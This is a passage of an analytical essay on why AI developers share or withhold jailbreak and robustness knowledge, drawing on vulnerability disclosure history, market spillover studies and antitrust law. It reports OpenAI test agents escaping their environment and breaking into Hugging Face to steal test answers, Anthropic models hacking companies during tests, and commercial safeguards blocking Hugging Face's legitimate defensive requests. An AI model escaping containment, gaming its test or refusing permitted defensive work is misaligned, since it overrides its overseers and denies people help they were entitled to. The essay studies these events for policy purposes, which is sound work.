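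Security companies still seem to hold very different information. In *A Different Cup of TI?* (2020), Xander Bouwman and colleagues compared data from two leading commercial suppliers. For the 22 groups of attackers that both suppliers said they tracked, their technical signs of an attack, such as malicious network addresses, overlapped by only 2.5% to 4% on average. When both had the same sign, one typically had it about a month after the other. Customers of either supplier could therefore gain a lot if the two pooled their data, although it's unclear from the study how many of the signs would ever have stopped an attack.

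Pooling data doesn't always produce new information. In 2022 Bouwman and colleagues studied a coalition of more than 4,000 volunteers who had exchanged data on online crime related to the pandemic. Most of what the coalition published came from sources that the industry already had. Existing detection systems had already flagged 58% of the entries on its main list of malicious websites, but only 25% of the small part that actually concerned COVID-19. The coalition added the most where its members looked for threats that others had not yet covered.

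### How software flaws came to have deadlines

Software companies once had little reason to hurry to fix flaws that were reported to them privately. Researchers who lost patience sometimes published the details, which criminals could also read. Coordinated vulnerability disclosure developed as a compromise between private reporting and public disclosure.

In November 1988 the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine, disabled thousands of computers on the early internet. The US government responded by funding a coordination centre, now called CERT/CC, at Carnegie Mellon University. CERT/CC receives reports of flaws, tells all the affected suppliers, and publishes an advisory once they have fixes. In 2000 it set a normal limit of 45 days, after which it would publish whether or not a fix was ready, so suppliers could no longer keep a flaw secret by ignoring the report.

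Google went further in 2014 with Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' software as well as Google's own. The team gives a supplier 90 days to fix a flaw, then publishes the details. Google reported that suppliers took an average of 52 days to fix the flaws Project Zero reported in 2021, down from about 80 days in 2018. The deadline may have sped up fixes, but suppliers might have become faster anyway, and Google had no comparison group.

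Bug bounties, which pay people for reporting flaws, began with Netscape in 1995. They give people who find a flaw a reason to tell the supplier instead of selling it to criminals. But the payment often comes with a confidentiality agreement that has no end date, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that this removes the pressure of a deadline. Under the older norm, the finder kept quiet publicly for a few months but could privately warn other affected companies in the meantime.

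### Whether publicity speeds up fixes

*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), by Ashish Arora, Ramayya Krishnan, Rahul Telang and Yubao Yang, is the best-known attempt to measure how making a flaw public affects patching. They tracked flaws recorded by CERT/CC and the website SecurityFocus, and estimated that publication made a patch nearly two and a half times as likely at any given moment.

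The Shape of Code blog's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) reanalysed the data and found that public flaws went unpatched for longer than private ones. It suggests that this is because people tend to report the most dangerous flaws privately, and suppliers fix those first. After allowing for severity and other differences, it concludes that patches for privately reported flaws took about 35% longer than patches for public ones.

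That conclusion seems to have the sign backwards. In this type of model, a positive coefficient means a patch is more likely on any given day, so it arrives sooner. For a flaw of average severity, the blog's coefficients imply that private reporting multiplied the daily chance of a patch by 2.8 in 2001, by 1.4 in 2002 and by 0.7 in 2003. Only the 2003 figure supports the idea that publicity speeds up fixes. The blog also describes its model's quality as very poor, so this is weak evidence against the result from Arora and his co-authors. It does suggest that their result depends on how well the analysis separates publicity from severity.

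Publicity can also attract attackers. In 2006 Arora, Anand Nandkumar and Telang found that when a supplier patched a flaw that had been secret, attacks on it jumped and then gradually declined. A patch shows attackers where the flaw was, and many users take weeks to install it. Attacks fell when a supplier patched a flaw that was already public.

Competition may also push suppliers to patch faster. In *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities*, Arora, Forman and colleagues (2010) studied flaws that several suppliers had in common. They found that suppliers patched faster when rivals had the same flaw, and also when companies in other markets had it. If AI developers behave similarly, telling all of them about a shared jailbreak could speed up fixes. But competition does not always have this effect. Between 2009 and 2018, suppliers of web browsers, which, like many chatbots, are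 free to users, released patches faster when the market was more concentrated.

### Getting reports to every affected AI developer

In 2025, 34 researchers proposed adapting these practices to AI. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) summarises the plan. Many people who find a flaw tell nobody, or tell only one developer when several have the same problem. They may fear legal action, because a developer's terms of service can forbid the testing that reveals flaws.

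The researchers propose that anyone who finds a flaw fill in a standard report identifying the system, the steps to reproduce the flaw and how often it appears. Developers would promise not to sue people who follow agreed rules. A new Disclosure Coordination Center would send each report to the affected developers and to others who could help, such as companies that host models or build products on them. It would also set a publication date and consider requests for more time. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes how developers could subscribe to reports by label, so that Meta, for example, would automatically receive any marked "Llama 3.3".

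Some of the same researchers later surveyed 12 reporting systems run by developers, security bodies and incident databases, and consulted 49 experts (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, *FLARE-AI*). They found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors, even when the competitors' models probably have the same flaw. The systems also require different information. OpenAI's bug bounty form has seven fields, while a form from MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, has 53. Someone who finds a flaw and wants to warn a dozen organisations might spend a day or more filling in forms. The survey could only examine what operators publish about their systems, so it could have missed private exchanges such as the Frontier Model Forum's.

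The group built a tool, also called FLARE-AI, that turns one set of answers into a report for many recipients. It suggests recipients based on which model is affected, and the finder decides whether to send the report. Only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports directly when the tool launched in July 2026, according to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026). Nobody has yet measured whether the tool leads to more reports or faster fixes.

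A single reporting form helps only if developers accept the reports submitted through it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found in August 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers with a definite route for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a jailbreak that had produced step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply. Developers may stay silent for legal reasons, because acknowledging a report creates a record that someone could later use to show they had been negligent.

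Anthropic's newer programme for jailbreaks related to hacking lets anyone submit one without signing a confidentiality agreement, and finders may report the same jailbreak to other companies. Anthropic set up this programme after the government restricted Fable 5. Its programme for biological, chemical and nuclear weapons still has stricter rules. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, since the weapons risks are no less severe. They want an independent organisation to receive jailbreaks, grade them by a common standard, notify every affected developer at once and pay the finders from a fund financed by the developers.

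### When there is no clean patch

A software patch usually removes a particular mistake in the code, but a jailbreak may have no single cause to remove, and a reworded version may get past whatever the developer adds. Google excludes jailbreaks from its disclosure programme for this reason, saying that fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks given only a few examples. Anthropic's quick fix for the technique Amazon found supports their view, at least in that case.

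A deadline therefore needs a definition of "fixed". The reports that Longpre and Appel propose would help, because they record how often a flaw produces a bad answer. A coordinator could require, for example, that a jailbreak that worked half the time work less than 1% of the time, even when testers reword it. Without such a standard, one developer could declare a flaw fixed after blocking a single phrase, while another spent months retraining its model.

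Shared flaws make it harder to time disclosure too. If five developers have the same flaw and each has an independent 80% chance of fixing it within 90 days, the chance that all five finish in time is 33%. If the coordinator publishes on day 90, users of the slower developers' models are exposed. If the coordinator waits for all five, the slowest developer controls when everyone else can learn from the flaw and has no effective deadline.

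Telling more companies also increases the risk of a leak. If each of 12 recipients has a 2% chance of leaking the details before publication, the chance that at least one does is 22%. That risk is unnecessary if the jailbreak works on only one company's model, but if it works on all 12 companies' models, telling only one company leaves the other 11 unaware of it. A coordinator could reduce the risk by first testing which models are vulnerable and sending the full details only to their developers.

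An AI developer that runs a model on its own servers can install a new classifier for every user at once, so attackers can't exploit the weeks in which people put off an update, as they can with software companies' products. Developers of open-weight models can release a safer version, but they can't recall the copies that people have already downloaded. Publishing a jailbreak for such a model would leave those copies vulnerable indefinitely, however long the coordinator waited before publishing it.

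## Market data: who pays for one company's failure

A developer has more reason to help fix a flaw in a rival's model if the rival's failures also hurt the developer. In the worked decision on sharing, k was the harm a rival's incident does to the developer, and g was the developer's gain from customers who leave the rival. Nobody has measured either for AI. In other industries, researchers have estimated the difference between them by tracking competitors' sales and share prices after one company's failure.

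One company's failure can hurt its competitors through contagion, in which buyers decide that every company's product is dangerous or regulators impose new rules on all of them. It can also help competitors through the competition effect, in which buyers switch to a company they think is safer. One incident can cause both, and a competitor's results reflect only the net effect.

An event study estimates that net effect from share prices. Researchers work out how a company's shares normally move with the stock market, use this to predict their return around the day of the news, and compare the prediction with what happened:

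abnormal return = actual return − (a + b × market return),

where a and b come from an earlier period. If a = 0, b = 1.2, the market falls 1% and the shares fall 4%, the abnormal return is −2.8%. When the bad news is about a competitor, a negative abnormal return means that contagion outweighed competition. To separate the two effects, researchers compare different kinds of competitor, such as those that closely resemble the failed company and those that don't.

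Small effects are hard to detect this way. If a rival's incident cost a developer a net $60 million, as in the first version of the worked decision, and the developer was worth $100 billion, its shares should fall by 0.06%. Shares often move more than that on an ordinary day.

### Lead paint in toys

In 2007 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission issued 212 recalls of toys and other children's products, many because of lead paint. Freedman, Kearney and Lederman (2012) found in *Product Recalls, Imperfect Information, and Spillover Effects* that companies with no recalls also lost a lot of sales. Their 2009 working paper puts the loss at about 25% for infant and preschool toys at Christmas, compared with 2005.

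Parents had good reason to suspect the other companies. About half of the year's toy recalls involved lead, and 95% involved toys from China, where nearly all the large toy companies had their factories. The recalls therefore exposed a risk in how the whole industry worked. A company with safe paint might have gained by helping its competitors test theirs, since the quarter of its Christmas sales at stake would have paid for a lot of testing.

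The recalls may not explain the whole drop. A weak economy is an unlikely cause, because book sales held steady that year and video game sales rose. But household spending on toys and games also rose, so some parents probably bought fewer toys and paid more for each.

Two of the recalls suggest that the effect on competitors depends heavily on how similar their products are to the recalled ones. After the toy company RC2 recalled Thomas the Tank Engine trains, its Christmas sales of Thomas vehicles fell by 58.5%, after adjusting for sales earlier in the year. Other companies' sales of Thomas vehicles fell by 42.9%, although RC2 had made the recalled ones. When Mattel recalled Dora the Explorer figures, its sales of Dora figures and playsets fell by 53%, but other companies' sales of Dora toys rose by more than 40%. Most Thomas toys are trains or train accessories, so parents could easily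 confuse a safe one with a recalled one. The other Dora products included umbrellas and a toy kitchen, which parents would be unlikely to mistake for a recalled figure.

Share prices show a milder version of the same pattern. Between late May and the end of 2007, shares in toy companies with recalls fell by 25.6% and shares in those without fell by 7.6%, while the market as a whole had no comparable drop. Freedman and colleagues could not trace the 7.6% fall to particular recalls because they were too close together. Of the 25 recalls they studied, 23 had another recall within the surrounding 21-day window.

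### Breaches, air crashes and a reactor

Studies of computer security have found that an attack on one company can lower or raise the share prices of others. In February 2000 attackers flooded Yahoo, eBay, Amazon and other websites with traffic until they stopped working. Michael Ettredge and Vernon Richardson found that shares in internet companies that had not been attacked also fell. In 2004 Huseyin Cavusoglu, Birendra Mishra and Srinivasan Raghunathan reported that companies lost about 2.1% of their market value within two days of announcing a breach, while companies that sold security products gained about 1.4%. Those sellers gained because breaches increase demand for protection, not because they won customers from a competitor.

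In a 2017 study, Kelly Martin, Abhishek Borah and Robert Palmatier examined breaches affecting 414 public companies. A breach tended to hurt the company's rival too, but the more severe it was, the better the rival did, possibly because a small breach looks like something that could happen to any company, while a huge one suggests that the breached company was careless.

The number of competitors matters as well. Larry Lang and René Stulz found in 1992 that when a company announced its bankruptcy, its competitors lost about 1% of their value on average. They lost more if their shares had usually moved in step with the bankrupt company's. But in industries with few companies and little debt, the competitors gained. Air crashes seem to have similar effects. Airlines that shared many routes with the airline that crashed did better on the stock market than those that shared few, presumably because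 passengers could switch to them.

The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 is the usual example of contagion. Two 1983 studies, one by Robert Bowen, Richard Castanias and Lane Daley and the other by Joanne Hill and Thomas Schneeweis, found that other electric utilities' shares also fell, and that utilities with more nuclear power lost more. However, most Americans then had to buy electricity from their local utility, so the other utilities had no customers to win, and g in the worked decision was close to zero. Contagion among AI developers could be just as strong and still do the failed company's competitors less net harm, because they would gain some of its customers.

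One AI developer's failure could help or hurt its rivals. There are only a few frontier developers, and customers can switch easily, which favours competition. But outsiders can't easily tell how carefully each one works, and many jailbreaks and prompt injections carry over between companies' models, which favours contagion.

### After the break-in at Hugging Face

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models, announced that an intruder had reached some of its internal datasets and credentials. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the whole attack. Five days later, OpenAI said the agents were its own. It had been testing their hacking skills with some safeguards deliberately switched off, and they escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test.

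This is one of the few chances to see how people react to a serious failure at one AI developer. It wasn't strictly a robustness failure, because nobody was trying to make the agents misbehave.

As with lead paint, one company's failure was a good reason to check the others, and other developers soon found that they had the same problem. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that on July 30 Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. According to the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, Anthropic had investigated because of the attack on Hugging Face, and Meta later found similar incidents of its own.

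The political reaction was mostly contagion. Two members of the House of Representatives introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require every developer of the most powerful systems to be able to shut them down. Members of Congress wrote to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic for more information, and Senator Bernie Sanders asked them and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg to pause AI development. But some of these demands came after Anthropic's disclosure, so they were partly a response to its own failures. A bill that has only been introduced also burdens the industry far less than one that has passed. And regulators don't always treat developers alike. The previous month's export controls had applied only to Anthropic's models.

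*OpenAI-linked Hugging Face breach raises AI risk fears* (Tarre, 2026) reports that security specialists also treated the break-in as a problem with AI agents in general. At least in this case, one company's failure increased the demand for sharing. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reports that executives at other AI companies wanted to know more about what went wrong. According to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026), Hugging Face's chief executive asked OpenAI to release the details for others to study and to provide $100 million of computing power for cyber defence.

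Some companies also used the incident to promote a competing approach. Nvidia, Microsoft, Hugging Face and others launched the Open Secure AI Alliance to build and share open security tools. They pointed out that Hugging Face had used an open-weight Chinese model, GLM 5.2, to contain the attack. SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) explains that safeguards on commercial models had blocked Hugging Face's requests for help.

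Customers appear to have barely reacted, judging by the records of Ramp, which issues corporate cards and handles bills for American businesses. The table shows the share of Ramp's customers that paid each developer. The June figures come from Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*, the August figures from Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026), and the October figures from Kharazian's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026).

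| Month in 2026 | Paid OpenAI | Paid Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| June, before the incident | 39.5% | 42.4% |
| August | 39.8% | 43.8% |
| October | 40.6% | 44.8% |

The share of businesses paying any AI company rose in both September and October, to 56.8%, which suggests that contagion did not drive buyers away from AI. OpenAI's share also rose slightly, though it should have fallen if the incident had driven its customers to competitors. Anthropic's share rose by more, but it was already gaining on OpenAI before July. OpenAI's customers also had little reason to leave, since the agents had attacked other companies. A failure that exposed customers' own files might have had a much larger effect.

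These figures may not show a change among the biggest customers, because 1% of businesses provide 80% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from Ramp's customers. Median AI spending in that top 1% fell by 9.7% in August, to $7,205 per employee. Ramp suggests ordinary explanations, including summer holidays and price cuts. By October the figure had reached $10,200. Technology companies are also overrepresented among Ramp's customers, and many of the largest corporations are not included.

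Share prices are not useful evidence here. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had publicly traded shares in July, and the shares of the large companies that had invested in them respond to many other things. Anthropic's disclosure also came only nine days after OpenAI's, so even daily prices would have given researchers little time to observe a competition effect before Anthropic had bad news of its own.

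One incident couldn't settle the question anyway. Suppose Anthropic's share of customers normally varies by about 0.6 percentage points from month to month, and each incident at a competitor adds 0.3 points. Researchers would need about 16 separate incidents before the average effect was twice its standard error, a common threshold for treating a result as more than chance. AI has had very few incidents on this scale, and two of the best documented, the restrictions on Anthropic's models and the break-in at Hugging Face, happened within about six weeks of each other.

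### Do buyers pay for robustness?

One hypothesis is that safety failures put buyers off AI altogether, while capability failures send them to a competitor. Anthropic can easily show a customer that Claude solves a problem ChatGPT can't, but if ChatGPT does something dangerous, Anthropic will struggle to show that Claude is safer, because such failures are rare. If so, developers would have good reason to share safety research, though they would still spend too little on it.

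Ramp's figures don't support the first part of this hypothesis, at least for a failure that didn't harm customers. Customers can also compare refusals easily by giving two models the same request, although the argument depends on all safety failures being hard to compare. Hugging Face, for example, found a model that would answer. A developer can therefore win customers with a classifier that wrongly blocks fewer harmless requests, and it might want to keep that advantage to itself.

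The opposing view is that competition will supply robustness without sharing. This is most convincing for prompt injection, which can harm the customer that pays for the agent. Customers can also leave easily. Kharazian found in *Anthropic's breakout month* that 16% of businesses were already paying both OpenAI and Anthropic, twice the share of a year earlier. Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* calls the cost of switching between the two companies' models "minimal".

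Businesses may soon have more reason to care about prompt injection. Customer support teams' share of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October. Support agents read messages from strangers, which exposes them to these attacks.

Developers already advertise their models' robustness. OpenAI and Anthropic publish the results of attacks on their own defences, and Gray Swan's prompt-injection contest let buyers compare 13 named models. Some models have improved quickly under these conditions. For example, attacks from the contest worked far less often on Gemini 3 Pro than on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Competition may have contributed, though Google might have made the improvement anyway.

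Evidence that buyers choose or pay more for robust models is much weaker. Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, mostly explains customers' choices by price and by how well the models write code. In October the fastest-growing developer in Ramp's data was SpaceXAI, which gained 2.2 percentage points to reach 6.3% of businesses. SpaceXAI excludes jailbreaks from its flaw-reporting programme, but that doesn't seem to have put buyers off. They may not know about the exclusion, or they may see jailbreaks as a danger to other people.

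Some safety measures may even drive customers away. *OpenAI випереджає Anthropic серед бізнес-користувачів* (Syzov, 2026), a Ukrainian article on Ramp's data, reports that Kharazian blamed the disappointing uptake of Anthropic's Fable 5 on its price and on rules that required the company to keep customers' data. Anthropic had told users it would keep their data for 30 days. Keeping data can help a developer find misuse, but customers notice the loss of privacy immediately and may never notice an attack that the data helped to stop.

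Competition could reward robustness more if buyers had results they could trust and compare. Developers often choose their own tests, so buyers can't compare the published success rates directly. Better comparisons would mainly strengthen the incentive to prevent attacks that harm buyers themselves. A business that wants an agent to answer its email has little reason to pay extra for a model that also refuses to help a stranger make a weapon.

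## Testimony and surveys: why developers hold back, and the part antitrust law plays

People who work at an AI company can often explain why it didn't share a particular technique, which can't be learned from sales figures or share prices. However, they may not know every reason and may not want to give the real one. They mention lack of time, results too small to publish, commercial advantage, bad publicity, the danger of helping attackers, and legal risk. The legal risk comes mainly from antitrust law, which limits agreements between competitors.

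### What insiders say

*On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 essay, draws on public comments and the author's conversations with current and former employees of AI companies. The author is confident that frontier developers keep some safety research to themselves but much less sure why, and suspects that the reasons are mostly ordinary. Writing a good paper takes researchers away from other work, and companies rushing to release models put their own products first. Much safety work is also engineering that builds on published methods. A small change that reduced a classifier's false alarms might never become a paper, even though it would be useful to a rival.

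Two accounts of how much safety research OpenAI publishes differ, but they describe different research and could both be right. Calvin French-Owen, a former employee, wrote in July 2025 that many staff worked on practical dangers such as prompt injection and help with biological weapons, and that OpenAI did not publish most of this work. Robustness belongs mostly to this category. Leo Gao, a researcher at the company, wrote that it did publish most of its research on risks to humanity's survival. Steven Adler, another former employee, said colleagues had pushed back on several projects that would have drawn attention to those risks.

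The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind researchers had to wait six months before publishing "strategic" papers on generative AI and had to convince several colleagues first. Former staff said the company had become wary of papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look worse than theirs. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in mid-2026 that open-weight models trailed closed ones in hacking ability by four to seven months, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. If DeepMind's rule applies to safeguards, a safeguard against hacking might therefore become public only after open-weight models without it had caught up with the closed models of six months earlier.

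According to the essay, two Anthropic researchers gave a more favourable account. One said in late 2023 that the company's policy was to publish safety research even when this hurt it commercially, though it did not publish everything. The other said more recently that researchers were generally free to publish but weighed how useful a paper would be against the effort of writing it.

The essay adds some commercial motives, which are the author's own hypotheses. A developer might want customers to see it as the only safe choice, or expect stricter laws and want to be the first to comply. It might also keep quiet about a defence it considers too expensive to use, because critics would ask why the defence wasn't in use. One former OpenAI policy researcher did confirm a related obstacle: publishing a problem was much harder without a solution. This is common in robustness research, since many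 jailbreaks have no clean fix.

Employees of self-driving car companies have described commercial motives more openly. In interviews that Sandhaus and colleagues published in 2025, employees treated safety knowledge as private property that gave their companies an edge. Some also worried that crash data would reveal how their systems worked, because the way a company collects and labels data shows how it plans to use that data. An AI developer might have the same worry about a classifier's training examples.

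Most of these objections depend on whether the developer publishes its work or tells only its rivals.

| Reason for holding back | If the developer publishes | If it tells rivals privately |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of time | A good paper takes a lot of work | A call or a short note may be enough |
| Small results | May not seem worth a paper | Can still save a rival some work |
| Commercial advantage | Rivals benefit | Rivals benefit |
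| Bad publicity | Critics learn of unsolved problems | Little exposure unless someone leaks |
| Help for attackers | Attackers can read it too | Little help unless someone leaks |
| Antitrust law | Little risk, because the developer acts alone | Some risk |

Sharing privately would ease most of these problems, but antitrust law matters most there. It is therefore a plausible reason for companies not to talk to each other, but it doesn't explain well why a company would decide not to publish. Google DeepMind's six-month wait, for example, must have had some other cause.

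### How far to trust these explanations

Accounts from a handful of employees don't show how common each reason is. Surveys can reach more people, although the best-known one on this subject concerns ordinary computer security. In a 2019 study, Alain Mermoud and co-authors sent a questionnaire to members of a Swiss centre where organisations exchange information about cyber threats, and 262 replied. They found several significant associations between members' attitudes and expectations, such as whether they expected something in return, and how often or how intensively they shared.

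But everyone in the survey had already joined a group for sharing information, so the results are weak evidence about organisations that refuse to join. The same people reported both their beliefs and their behaviour. Expecting favours in return may lead people to share more, but they could also come to expect favours because they share a lot and receive more in return.

There are further reasons to treat testimony about AI developers with caution. An employee whose paper gets stuck in review may hear only that the lawyers objected, and may repeat this in good faith without knowing that executives also wanted to protect a lead. People who have left a company may be freer to speak, but some left because they were unhappy with it. Current employees may hold back because a blunt account of their employer's motives could get them fired.

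Blaming antitrust law also sounds better than admitting to wanting an advantage over rivals, which invites criticism. It makes a company seem willing to cooperate and holds the government responsible for the delay. Companies may also hope to get an exemption they could use for other purposes. The legal explanation may still be true, but a company would have reason to give it even if it were false.

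### When talks between rivals break the law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Felstead (2025) explains in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that courts consider some agreements between competitors automatically illegal, or illegal "per se", including agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output. The court does not ask whether the companies had a good reason or whether anyone suffered. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", examining the facts and weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

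Suppose Alder, one of the two developers in the earlier examples, gives Birch the design of a safeguard classifier. This should be fairly easy to defend under the rule of reason, because both still set their own prices and release dates, and Birch's customers get a better product. But if the two also agree that neither will release a new model until both have installed the classifier, they have restricted output, and a court might find the agreement automatically illegal.

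A safety motive doesn't necessarily protect an agreement between competitors from antitrust law. The National Society of Professional Engineers banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that justification in 1978. The precedent is a bigger obstacle to a coordinated delay than to an exchange of techniques, because companies that exchange techniques can argue that customers get better products, a benefit antitrust law already recognises.

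The antitrust risk also depends on how companies reach a decision. In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed that when one developer's model shows a dangerous ability, the others should pause work on similar models. Felstead considers it safe for each developer to decide this alone, because Section 1 applies only to agreements, and equally safe to pause because a law requires it. A contract between developers to pause would be much riskier. Using a shared auditor who tells everyone when to pause would carry a risk somewhere in between, since the developers could point to an independent test but would still be restricting output together.

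Even a lawful conversation can turn to subjects that create antitrust risk. Two engineers discussing a jailbreak might go on to discuss when the fixed model will be released or how much the new classifier costs to run. If their companies' prices later rose together, a plaintiff could use the conversation as evidence of collusion. The Department of Justice, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state governments, and private companies and individuals can all sue. Private plaintiffs who win can usually collect three times their losses.

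In 2000, the Department of Justice and the FTC issued general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which described "safety zones" for projects unlikely to harm competition. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 as out of date. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner at the FTC and now its chair, voted against the withdrawal.

Withdrawing the guidelines did not change the law or stop developers from cooperating. The Frontier Model Forum announced its members' information-sharing agreement three months later, and in the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, but only those already released. Felstead's *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026) suggests that they may have left out unreleased models for fear of regulators, though each company already had enough commercial reason to keep those models from its closest competitor.

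Existing law gives companies some protection. An American statute on joint research limits damages to a plaintiff's actual losses, instead of three times that amount, if the partners notify the government of their project. Companies can also ask the Department of Justice to review a plan in advance. In Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, an antitrust lawyer argues that existing options give developers more room for joint safety work than the public debate suggests.

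These options suit planned projects better than emergencies. Two companies that wanted to build a shared set of jailbreak tests could notify the government and wait for a review, which often takes months. A researcher who discovers that a rival's model will help people make a weapon can't wait that long. The Just Security article argues that the law is too unclear for a company's lawyers to let researchers contact their counterparts directly. It reports that employees often give this explanation in off-the-record meetings, so outsiders can't check these accounts.

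### The precedent for cyber threats

In 2014 the Department of Justice and the FTC found that some companies were also reluctant to share information about hackers because their lawyers had warned them about antitrust law. The agencies issued a joint statement that the law should not stand in the way of legitimate sharing. This reassured companies about enforcement by the two agencies, but it could not prevent private lawsuits or claims under state law.

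Congress went further 20 months later with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets companies exchange signs of cyber threats or ways to defend against them without violating antitrust law, provided they do so for cybersecurity. According to the Just Security article, the act may have changed little about what was legal, but made companies much more certain of it.

The testimony and surveys do not measure how much more companies shared because of the antitrust exemption in the 2015 law. The history of other industries suggests that antitrust law was not the main obstacle. The anti-virus companies and von Hippel's steelmakers shared with direct competitors without such an exemption, while the phishing take-down companies withheld lists that they sold. Differences in what companies stood to lose seem to explain this pattern better than differences in the law.

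Whether the 2015 law protects AI developers is uncertain. Felstead sees some merit in the argument that it already covers relevant research, while the Just Security article argues that it does not cover the new risks. The answer may depend on the type of attack. A prompt injection that steals a user's files looks much like an ordinary computer attack. A jailbreak that gets a chatbot to explain how to make a chemical weapon doesn't harm any computer, so it fits the law less well.

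The 2015 law is also temporary. It lapsed in October 2025, after ten years, and Congress revived it through short extensions. In July 2026, a summary by Senator Adam Schiff's office of a proposed AI law, *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, still described sharing information about cyber threats as permitted by current law. But a company deciding whether to build a permanent sharing system would have reason to worry about the next expiry date.

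### Distillation as a test case

Distillation is a good test of the antitrust explanation because American developers share an interest in preventing it. A Chinese company that secretly trains a model on Claude's answers, for example, can use that model to compete with OpenAI and Google as well as Anthropic. If American developers still fail to cooperate, lack of motive is probably not the reason.

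Developers could also learn a lot from each other. According to Schiff's office, Anthropic caught Chinese companies using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. That is an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which might not look suspicious until someone connects the accounts. Developers could check whether they see the same network addresses or patterns of behaviour. They could also compare hashed prompts, which are codes computed from the text of each request. If the codes match, both companies received the same prompt, and neither has to reveal its users' words to find out. Simple hashing fails if the attacker changes even one word, so companies would need other signs too.

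In April 2026, news reports said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information to detect distillation. But a later Just Security article said that American companies were not working together to stop it, because of antitrust fears. The article cited Chris Meserole, the executive director of the Frontier Model Forum, which all three companies belong to. According to the article, he told Congress that antitrust law had made members cautious even about discussing ways to detect distillation, and that they had not discussed countermeasures at all.

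These accounts are compatible if they refer to different activities. The April reports were about detection, which Meserole's remark allows for. Meserole said the Forum's members had not discussed countermeasures with each other, but each company may still have taken measures of its own. The broader statement in the Just Security article is accurate for joint countermeasures but leaves out the work on detection.

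In written testimony from June 4, 2026, Meserole described a good deal of other sharing. All six members of the Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had joined its agreement to exchange information on vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Meserole asked for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law, and said guidance on distillation would be especially valuable. The Forum has a policy against lobbying, and Meserole did not endorse any bill in the testimony.

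The difference between detection and countermeasures makes sense legally. If Alder tells Birch that an account looks suspicious, Birch can still decide for itself what to do. If they agree to cut off the same customers, they are acting together against a third party, and if they agree to delay releasing their models, they are restricting output. The Just Security article acknowledges that coordinated limits on model releases could be automatically illegal.

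Distillation is therefore fairly good evidence that antitrust law discourages joint action, at least when everyone would otherwise benefit. It is much weaker evidence that the law prevents companies from sharing robustness techniques, because sharing a new type of probe doesn't require anyone to refuse a customer or delay a product.

### What the 2026 bill would allow

On July 23, 2026, Schiff, a Democrat, and the Republican senator Jim Banks introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, along with a House member from each party. The Just Security article was written by people with an interest in the bill. They had developed a proposal on the subject through the Law Reform Institute, which then advised the bill's sponsors. Schiff's office lists the institute and Google among the bill's supporters.

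The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* would exempt two kinds of cooperation from antitrust law. Companies could exchange information or assistance, including software, data and staff, to deal with certain serious AI risks. They could also agree to delay or limit the development, testing or release of AI to reduce those risks.

The bill covers AI that could substantially help someone build a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon, or that could seriously disrupt critical infrastructure. It also covers theft or distillation by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea that threatens national security, and AI that escapes human control or improves itself in a way that creates one of the other dangers. Finally, it covers vulnerability to unauthorised access if it could lead to any of these outcomes or the access would serve one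 of the four countries.

This would protect an exchange of jailbreaks that help people make weapons, but probably not jailbreaks that explain how to break into a locked car. It often wouldn't cover prompt injections either. An attack that a criminal used to steal a customer's files would be covered only if it created one of the listed dangers, while the same attack by Chinese state hackers would qualify more easily. Developers often don't know who is behind an attack when they first discover it, so they might not know whether they could safely share it.

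The exemption would therefore be strongest for weapons risks, where developers already have the most reason to share. The bill would do little about defences that developers keep private because they attract customers.

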